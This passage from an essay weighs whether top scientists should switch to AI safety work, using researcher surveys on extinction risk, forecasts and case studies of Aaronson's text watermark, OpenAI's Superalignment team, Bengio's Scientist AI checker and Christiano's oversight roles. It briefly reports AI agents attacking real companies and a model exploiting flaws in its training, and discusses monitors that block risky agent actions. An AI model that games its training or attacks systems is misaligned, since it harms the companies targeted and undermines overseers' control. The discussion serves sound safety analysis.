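These answers are consistent, because a researcher may think a problem is important but too hard to make progress on, or too early to study, as Ng did. The answers count against premise 5, at least as machine-learning researchers saw it in 2023. They are weaker evidence now that developers have seen AI agents attack real companies, which AI Impacts' respondents had not seen in 2024 either.

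Wanting more safety research is also different from wanting AI to slow down. In 2024, 34 per cent of respondents said they would be most optimistic if AI advanced faster over the next five years, 29 per cent preferred the current pace and 34 per cent a slower one. If the same mix of people answered both questions, at least 38 per cent of researchers wanted more safety research without wanting slower progress. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026 and nearly 40 per cent wanted developers of the most advanced systems to slow down. The sample is too small to show whether this share differs from the 34 per cent in 2024.

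### Extremely good and extremely bad outcomes

AI Impacts also asks respondents to divide 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". In 2022 the median respondent gave 10 per cent to "extremely good" and 5 per cent to "extremely bad", which covers outcomes such as human extinction. The mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14 per cent in 2022 to 9 per cent in 2023, according to Rose-Hulman's *Thousand Authors*, a set of class slides on the survey.

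Many respondents gave substantial weight to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. In 2023, 68 per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48 per cent of these optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad one. Among the pessimists, 59 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely good one. These answers support premise 2, that AI could turn out very well or very badly, better than they support any particular forecast.

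In a second set of questions, respondents directly estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. In 2024 the median estimate was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents put the risk at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent at 25 per cent or more.

The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 per cent when a few change their minds. Opinions also vary widely. Kauk (2026) notes in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90 per cent of answers to the general question in 2023 ran from 0 to 70 per cent.

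Kauk put the same question to 241 language models and got a median of 10 per cent, with the middle 90 per cent of answers between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. Eighteen per cent of the models' explanations referred to experts, researchers, polls or forecasters. The models probably learned the human figure from published surveys, so their agreement with it is not independent support.

Extinction isn't most researchers' main worry. In the 2024 survey, the share who thought a risk deserved substantial or extreme concern was 83 per cent for AI helping to spread false information, 77 per cent for large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46 per cent for powerful AI with the wrong goals. In another survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their primary concern in response to an open-ended question. The two surveys don't conflict, because a person can believe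 in a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and still think first of fraud or deepfakes.

### Who answers, and how the question is put

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace gives several reasons to doubt that the results arose because worried people were more likely to reply. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95 per cent of those who answered one question reached the end. Only 10.3 per cent of respondents said the social impact of smarter-than-human machines particularly interested them. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the subject still gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for the risk of extinction.

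That last check is the most convincing, since someone who has barely thought about a danger is unlikely to join a survey because of it. But the check applies to the 2023 survey, which had a response rate of 15 per cent rather than 10. AI Impacts also thinks the survey reaches too few people at the leading AI companies, which publish less at the venues it recruits from.

Other samples show how much results can depend on who is surveyed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 50 per cent among the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, ten times the figure for AI researchers in 2023. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group made up mostly of junior AI professionals, three-quarters of whom gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10 per cent chance.

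Selection can also bias surveys in the opposite direction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who were least concerned were also the least familiar with basic AI safety ideas. People may become worried when they learn the arguments, in which case a survey of all AI researchers understates the danger that an informed person would see. But it may instead be that worried people go looking for the arguments, and then a survey of safety researchers overstates that danger.

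Wording has large effects too. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises AI Impacts for framing its questions around extinction. Grace replies that the answers are similar across several versions, with medians of 5 or 10 per cent. But the median was 10 per cent among people asked about extinction caused by an inability to control AI, and 5 per cent for extinction caused by AI in any way, even though the first can't be more likely than the second.

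The format of the answer may affect estimates even more. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause was 5 per cent when people answered in percentages. When they filled in the blank in "1 in ...", the median was about one in 15 million, 750,000 times lower, according to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025). On the logarithmic model, a risk that small would not justify recruiting anyone to prevent it. Researchers who work with numbers may be less easily swayed by the format, but the gap is still a reason to treat their percentages as a rough expression of concern.

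### What forecasters expect

Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events, mostly over months or a few years. In the institute's 2022 tournament, they and specialists in existential risk spent months trying to persuade each other. The median superforecaster still put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4 per cent, while the median specialist put it at 3 per cent. Across both groups, excluding answers of zero, the middle 90 per cent of estimates ranged from about one in a million to 37 per cent.

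Superforecasters' track records are some reason to prefer their lower figure, but nobody has a record of forecasting events like this one. Accuracy on next year's elections may not carry over to a technology that could change what is possible. Even a 0.4 per cent risk would mean 32 million expected deaths, so the lower figure doesn't by itself make the research unimportant. But it makes the case for the research depend more on whether extra work would reduce the risk.

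The institute now runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. It asked them what share of the panel would later choose each of several descriptions of AI progress by 2030. The experts' average forecast for "rapid" progress, in which AI compresses years of research into days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer, was 23 per cent. An early summary, *Introducing LEAP*, reported this figure as the probability of rapid progress, and the institute corrected it after a reader pointed out the error. The two figures can differ. For example, a forecaster who is certain that 23 per cent of the panel will choose "rapid" may think there is no chance that most of the panel will.

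The panel's forecasts also support the worry about what people will do with aligned systems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts gave about a 25 per cent chance that two more of the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progressed rapidly. Without assuming rapid progress, the median expert and superforecaster expected the number to stay at about two.

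### Estimates of what precautions would change

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to estimating what effort would achieve. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds of a Delphi study, in which participants can revise their answers after seeing the group's. They judged how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They put the chance above 10 per cent for 18 of the risks if the world carried on as usual, but for only five if it took practical precautions: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

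So the experts thought that precautions could make a substantial difference, though a risk would cross the threshold whether it fell from 11 to 9 per cent or from 40 to 1. The study doesn't separate precautions that need new research from those that companies already know about. Addressing some of the remaining risks, such as unemployment and concentrated power, requires economists and lawmakers at least as much as technical researchers. The experts assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to those who govern it.

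### From more research to the ablest researchers

AI safety researchers know most about which problems are open, but they joined the field because they thought it important, and those who lost faith in it may have left. In a video interview, Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks. A survey of people who reason as he does will find that nearly all of them think the work is useful, whether or not it is. Machine-learning researchers outside the field have less stake in the answer but also know less about the work.

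Respondents can also want more safety research without wanting the most capable people to do it. Someone who wanted safety's share of conference papers to rise from 4 to 6 per cent would answer "more", but might expect competent engineers to write the additional papers. Wentworth could answer "about the same" and still want physicists to replace many of the people in the field. The best evidence on who is needed is still the hiring interviews, in which employers asked for experienced supervisors and managers as well as researchers.

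Bensinger's first question could be adapted to measure marginal value. A survey could ask respondents to estimate the risk of catastrophe if the field stayed at 1,100 people and if it had 2,200. Answers of 20 and 19 per cent would imply that each additional person reduces the risk by about 9 in a million on average. Respondents could also estimate the effect of the additional 1,100 people going into government instead.

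## What happened when leading researchers moved

Four well-known cases of researchers moving into safety work help show what can happen between a good idea and its use, but they can't give a success rate. People remember these moves partly because something came of them, and nobody has counted the leading scientists who tried safety research and quietly went back. Even if the four had been a random sample and all had succeeded, the true success rate could still be below half, since a 47 per cent rate would produce four successes in a row about one time in twenty.

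### Scott Aaronson's watermark

Scott Aaronson had spent most of his career studying what quantum computers can and can't do when he took leave from the University of Texas at Austin in 2022 to work at OpenAI. He was planning to stay a year when Filan (2023) interviewed him, but he stayed for two. He gave up research time but kept his professorship.

Aaronson recalls in *Theory and AI Alignment* that OpenAI's alignment team mainly wanted his help with debate between AI systems. Theorems in his field show how a weak but trustworthy checker can force a powerful, untrustworthy prover to tell the truth. But they apply only to claims stated in mathematics, and nobody knows how to state "this AI will be nice" that way. His best-known result at OpenAI was a method for watermarking text so that someone with a secret key can tell that a particular model wrote it.

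A language model gives each possible next word a probability and then picks one at random. (Strictly, it picks tokens, which are words or parts of words.) In Aaronson's scheme, the secret key and the last few words together determine a random-looking number r between 0 and 1 for each candidate. The model picks the candidate with the highest value of

r^(1/p)

where p is the candidate's probability. Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 0.7 and "grey" 0.3. If r is 0.5 for "overcast" and 0.8 for "grey", the values are 0.37 and 0.48, so the model writes "grey". Over many sentences it still writes "overcast" 70 per cent of the time, which is why the watermark doesn't make the writing worse.

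To check a text, someone with the key works out r for each word and adds up −ln(1 − r). Without a watermark, each word adds 1 on average. With a watermark, the chosen words tend to have high r, and a word chosen from two equally likely candidates adds 1.5 on average. After a hundred such choices, ordinary text scores about 100, give or take 10, and watermarked text scores about 150. The method can't mark a word that the model had no choice about, such as the 4 after "2 + 2 =".

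Hendrik Kirchner, a colleague at OpenAI, built and tested the watermarking scheme, but the company didn't deploy it. Aaronson says in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* that OpenAI's leaders worried mostly that customers would dislike watermarking and switch to a rival that didn't use it. The worry had some basis, as nearly 30 per cent of ChatGPT users surveyed in April 2023 said they would use it less if it had watermarks, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Willison (2024). Google DeepMind put a very similar method, SynthID, into its Gemini models but restricted access to the detector.

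The law then made companies more willing to watermark text. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated text so that machines can detect it. That month Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) announced a version of SynthID for future models and traced the approach to Aaronson's proposal. Some customers reacted as OpenAI had feared, and Daring Fireball's *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) objects to sacrificing any quality for a hidden signal. Aaronson replies that the model was choosing words at random anyway.

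In October, OpenAI set out its own plan in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. It will watermark ChatGPT's text by default only in the EU, and at first only approved researchers and expert organisations will have the detector, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*. Desmarais's *AI Text Watermarking* reports that the new method, textGrain, was detected in about 80 per cent of passages of some 150 words and 95 per cent of those twice as long. But the watermark is fragile. Replacing a tenth of the words in the longer passages with synonyms reduced detection from 92 to 66 per cent, and replacing a quarter reduced it to 17 per cent. The detector also wrongly flags about 1 per cent of unmarked passages, which would mean about a hundred false alarms in 10,000 honest essays.

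Aaronson produced something useful within months of arriving, probably because the problem suited his existing skills, so he largely escaped the pivot penalty. The effect of his watermarking idea on catastrophic risk is less clear. Colleagues in alignment told him they cared about stopping a superintelligence from wiping out humanity, not about students who cheat on essays. His work may also have made watermarking available only slightly sooner. A group at the University of Maryland published a different method in January 2023, so companies would probably have had some method ready when the law required one.

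Aaronson now runs a group in Austin that applies theoretical computer science to alignment, with a three-year grant from Coefficient Giving. After several years, he says he still has no systematic answer to what theorists can contribute, because almost all progress has come from experiment. One of the group's questions, posed by Paul Christiano, is whether there is always a checkable reason when a neural network has a property that would be an extraordinary coincidence in a random network. Aaronson and an undergraduate, John Dunbar, haven't answered it, but they have worked out which kinds of random network the question makes sense for.

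### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023, during Aaronson's leave, OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to solve, within four years, the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence. Its leaders were Jan Leike, who already ran alignment research there, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist. Sutskever had helped build AlexNet, the image-recognition system that convinced much of the field in 2012 that deep learning worked. He made alignment his main research focus, moving some of his time from capability research to safety.

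OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. That amount would become a smaller share of the total as the company acquired more. If a company has 100 units, promises 20 and then triples its total every year, the promised amount falls to about 7 per cent of the total after one year and less than 1 per cent after three.

The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and have it do much of the remaining work. People would then have to supervise systems cleverer than themselves. The team's best-known paper, from December 2023, tested a stand-in for this problem by having a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervise the much stronger GPT-4. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on the weak model's error-prone labels recovered about half of the gap between the weak model's performance and its own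 full ability. A method that reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers raised this to nearly 80 per cent. The results were much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, a task closer to how developers align real systems.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Sutskever had joined the board members who dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and lost his board seat when Altman returned days later. Leike said he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time. He wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received its promised share of computing power.

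Leike went to Anthropic within weeks to work on the same problems, and several colleagues followed, including Kirchner. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. In 2026 he signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Leopold Aschenbrenner was also on the team, and his essay had called for the best machine-learning researchers to join such projects. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 over an alleged leak, which he disputes, and he then started an investment fund.

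Researchers continued to develop the team's ideas after it ended. In 2026 Wen and colleagues gave AI agents the same problem of weak supervisors and strong models, and Chen and colleagues built automated alignment researchers to work on failures that tests can measure. Anthropic therefore gained some of what OpenAI lost, and the field probably lost time rather than the whole value of the research. But even Sutskever, who had about as much standing as any researcher could have, couldn't make OpenAI keep its promise.

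### Yoshua Bengio's two projects

Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work that made deep learning practical. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, he concluded that human-level AI might be much closer than he had thought, and in 2023 he turned his research to AI safety. He later stepped down as scientific director of Mila, the AI institute he had founded in Montreal.

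His first large project was the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments agreed to support after a summit in Britain in November 2023. He chairs a group of about a hundred experts who summarise the evidence on what advanced AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work. They published the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report makes no policy recommendations by design, so it's hard to trace its effect on any particular law.

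Chairing the report drew more on his reputation than on his ability to train models. Officials from rival countries and researchers who disagree about catastrophe all had to trust the chair, and few people could have won the trust of both groups. A count of research papers would miss this use of scientific talent. But governments wanted a report and would presumably have found another chair, so his contribution is the difference between his report and the one that person would have produced.

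In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit with about $30 million from donors. Its main idea is "Scientist AI", a system that has no goals of its own and is designed only to explain the world and estimate probabilities. It could check an AI agent's plans. If the agent proposed to delete a server's records, for example, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm, and a safeguard would block the action if that chance exceeded a set limit.

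This could prevent some disasters without anyone having to give the agent the right values. But the checker must understand the agent's plans well enough to estimate their consequences, so it may need to be about as capable as the agent. The limit on each action's risk must also be strict, because if the checker allowed a million actions that each had a one in 100,000 chance of serious harm, ten of them would cause serious harm on average.

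No leading AI company is known to use Scientist AI to protect its main products. LawZero's initial funding was less than 1/9,000 of what private investors put into American AI in 2025. A non-profit can choose a design that no company would risk its business on, but it needs a company or government to adopt the result.

### Paul Christiano, from research to oversight

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, when he gave up direct access to its models to found the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit focused on theory. He had already helped develop RLHF, which companies use widely. The centre's lasting products include an organisation as well as research. Its project to test models for dangerous abilities later became METR, under Beth Barnes, which was one of the groups that investigated OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face.

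In April 2024, Paul Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* describes his job as designing and running tests of the most advanced models, mainly for abilities that matter to national security, and advising on safeguards. Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to give the institute access to major models before release. The institute and its British counterpart tested a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Nobody has published evidence that the results changed either release.

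The Trump administration reorganised the institute in 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from its name. A new director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months, leaving the centre without a permanent leader, according to The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. By September, Christiano was a senior adviser to the centre rather than its head of safety.

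That month he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation and its safety and security committee. The committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a model, according to Cadena 3's *OpenAI incorpora a un destacado investigador crítico de la IA*. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) also puts him on the company's own board, but Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* (2026) specifies that he is a non-voting observer there.

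In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano warned of a meaningful risk that rapid progress would cause a catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term". He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify.

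OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra less than three weeks later. His committee oversees decisions of that kind, but there is no public evidence of whether he influenced this one. His appointment also limited his work for the government. He still advises it, but Cadena 3 reports that he will take no part in matters involving OpenAI or in evaluations of models, so the public testing centre lost some of his help with the work it had hired him to do.

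### What different employers can offer

| Place to work | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Advanced models, computing power and a direct route to use | Managers control priorities, resources and publication |
| Independent group | Freedom to pursue unpopular ideas and criticise companies | Little computing power and no authority over developers |
| University | Job security, students and time for theory | Limited access to the newest systems |
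| Government | Public authority and access to several companies | Changes of leadership and, so far, few powers to compel |
| Field-building organisation | Can help many others to contribute | Depends on good jobs and supervisors for the people it helps |

An idea often needs more than one kind of institution. Aaronson invented his watermark at a company, university cryptographers improved on it, a rival company deployed a similar one, and European legislators gave the rest of the industry a reason to follow.

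Mentoring is another reason for some researchers to choose a university. Aaronson recruits doctoral students and postdocs as well as proving theorems, and the field is short of experienced supervisors. But academics who work on advanced models may depend on companies for access to them, which can limit the independence a university is supposed to provide.

### The dispute over joining a frontier company

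Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in the same week that Christiano joined OpenAI's board. Coxon said that Anthropic and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control". Christiano also feared a loss of control, but he hoped to reduce the danger from inside a company.

People who favour joining an AI company argue that somebody there has to align its systems. Outsiders may invent good methods, but they can't apply them to an unreleased model or see how it behaves in training. Insiders can also influence the company's culture and warn the public if something goes badly wrong. The best evidence for this view is that Anthropic's staff caught Mythos Preview exploiting flaws in its training early enough to correct it, which nobody outside the company could have done.

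Opponents reply that a new employee has little authority and that commercial pressure favours safety research that helps sell the next model. Companies may reserve their most sensitive information for senior staff, so a recruit who hopes to sound the alarm may not learn what she needs to. She can probably sound it only once, because colleagues would then keep her away from sensitive work, and the evidence that alarms her may not convince a politician. Confidentiality agreements could also prevent her from taking a discovery elsewhere. Anyone a frontier company would hire for machine-learning research can probably do good research somewhere else.

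The Superalignment team's experience supports the worry about authority. If a chief scientist couldn't secure a resource the company had publicly promised, a junior researcher shouldn't expect to redirect the company. In October 2024, OpenAI also disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. Other companies may treat their safety staff better, though, and researchers can leave, as Leike did. His move to Anthropic gave it an advantage over OpenAI, which may put more pressure on OpenAI than arguing with managers would.

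Opponents also fear that recruits will speed up the race to powerful AI. Suppose a company has a 20 per cent chance of solving alignment, outside groups independently have an 80 per cent chance if they get enough time, and either success would be enough. A recruit who raises the company's chance by 0.01 percentage points helps only in the 20 per cent of cases where the outsiders fail, so she adds 0.002 points to the overall chance of success. If her work also brings powerful AI forward and lowers the outsiders' chance by more than 0.0025 points, she does net harm. But if the outsiders had only a 10 per cent chance, she could lower it by up to about 0.011 points before doing net harm.

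Much of the dispute is therefore about who is likely to solve alignment. People who expect the solution to look like ordinary deep-learning research tend to favour the companies, which have the models and computers. Others think today's methods will fail, so they see little benefit in improving those methods and more harm in developing AI faster.

The role matters as well as the company. Joining makes most sense for someone who has a specific safety project that requires an unreleased model, and some assurance that they can publish or that managers will act on their findings. It makes least sense for someone who would do capability research and hope to gain influence later. Very few people will be offered a third kind of role, a seat on a committee that can block a release.

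### Research or building the field

Field-building means recruiting, training and supporting other people who work on AI safety. 80,000 Hours considers it one of the most important careers for reducing catastrophic risk from AI and thinks many people now in research or policy should switch to it. It cites BlueDot, a team of seven whose courses have reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now work full-time on AI safety. If the courses made each of those people 10 percentage points more likely to enter the field, BlueDot accounts for about a hundred of those careers, or fourteen per team member.

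That figure may overstate the course's effect. A thousand alumni would be almost everyone in the 2025 headcount of 1,100, so either that count is much too low or BlueDot uses a broader definition of AI safety work. A course also adds less if its graduates take posts that others would have filled. If seventy of the hundred had equally good runners-up, the team added thirty careers, or about four per team member. That is still a large effect, but 80,000 Hours is a field-building organisation, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

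Field-building organisations find it hard to hire. IAPS, a policy research institute, received thousands of applications for one round of its fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied to help run it. Kairos, which trains students to organise university groups on AI safety, found that most of its participants went into research instead. One reason may be that field-building earns less recognition and, on average, less pay than technical research. 80,000 Hours also says it is easier to move from research into field-building than back again. A young scientist who is unsure which to choose could therefore start with research, unless she already has an unusual talent for teaching or organising.

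Research and recruiting aren't always alternatives. A senior researcher whose students go on to train others may do more for the field than a full-time recruiter, but only if she takes mentoring seriously.

### When ability points somewhere else

Someone can be an excellent researcher and still have a comparative advantage in another job. Bengio's reputation helped governments agree on a common account of the evidence, and Christiano's technical knowledge helped a government agency design tests. Other researchers could write some of the papers these two would have written, but few could take over their public roles. MIRI also moved towards policy, but it did so because it had lost hope in research.

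Policy work takes skills that brilliant scientists may lack, such as patience with committees and the ability to explain a risk without exaggerating it. A scientist could test her fit by advising a regulator part-time before leaving her laboratory. Management also takes skills that scientists may lack. According to 80,000 Hours, experienced safety staff sometimes manage people out of necessity, even though it isn't what they do best. A capable manager from another industry could let such researchers return to their own work.

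A specialist may do more good by working on another urgent problem. When researchers move to a distant field, their chance of producing a highly cited paper falls on average from 7 to 2 per cent. Suppose a virologist who prevents pandemics would become less productive by the same proportion if she moved to alignment. If the loss lasted, she should move only if a unit of alignment work were worth more than three and a half times a unit of pandemic prevention. She might instead test whether AI systems can help people make dangerous viruses, and develop safeguards against this, since a company or government agency would need the knowledge she already has.
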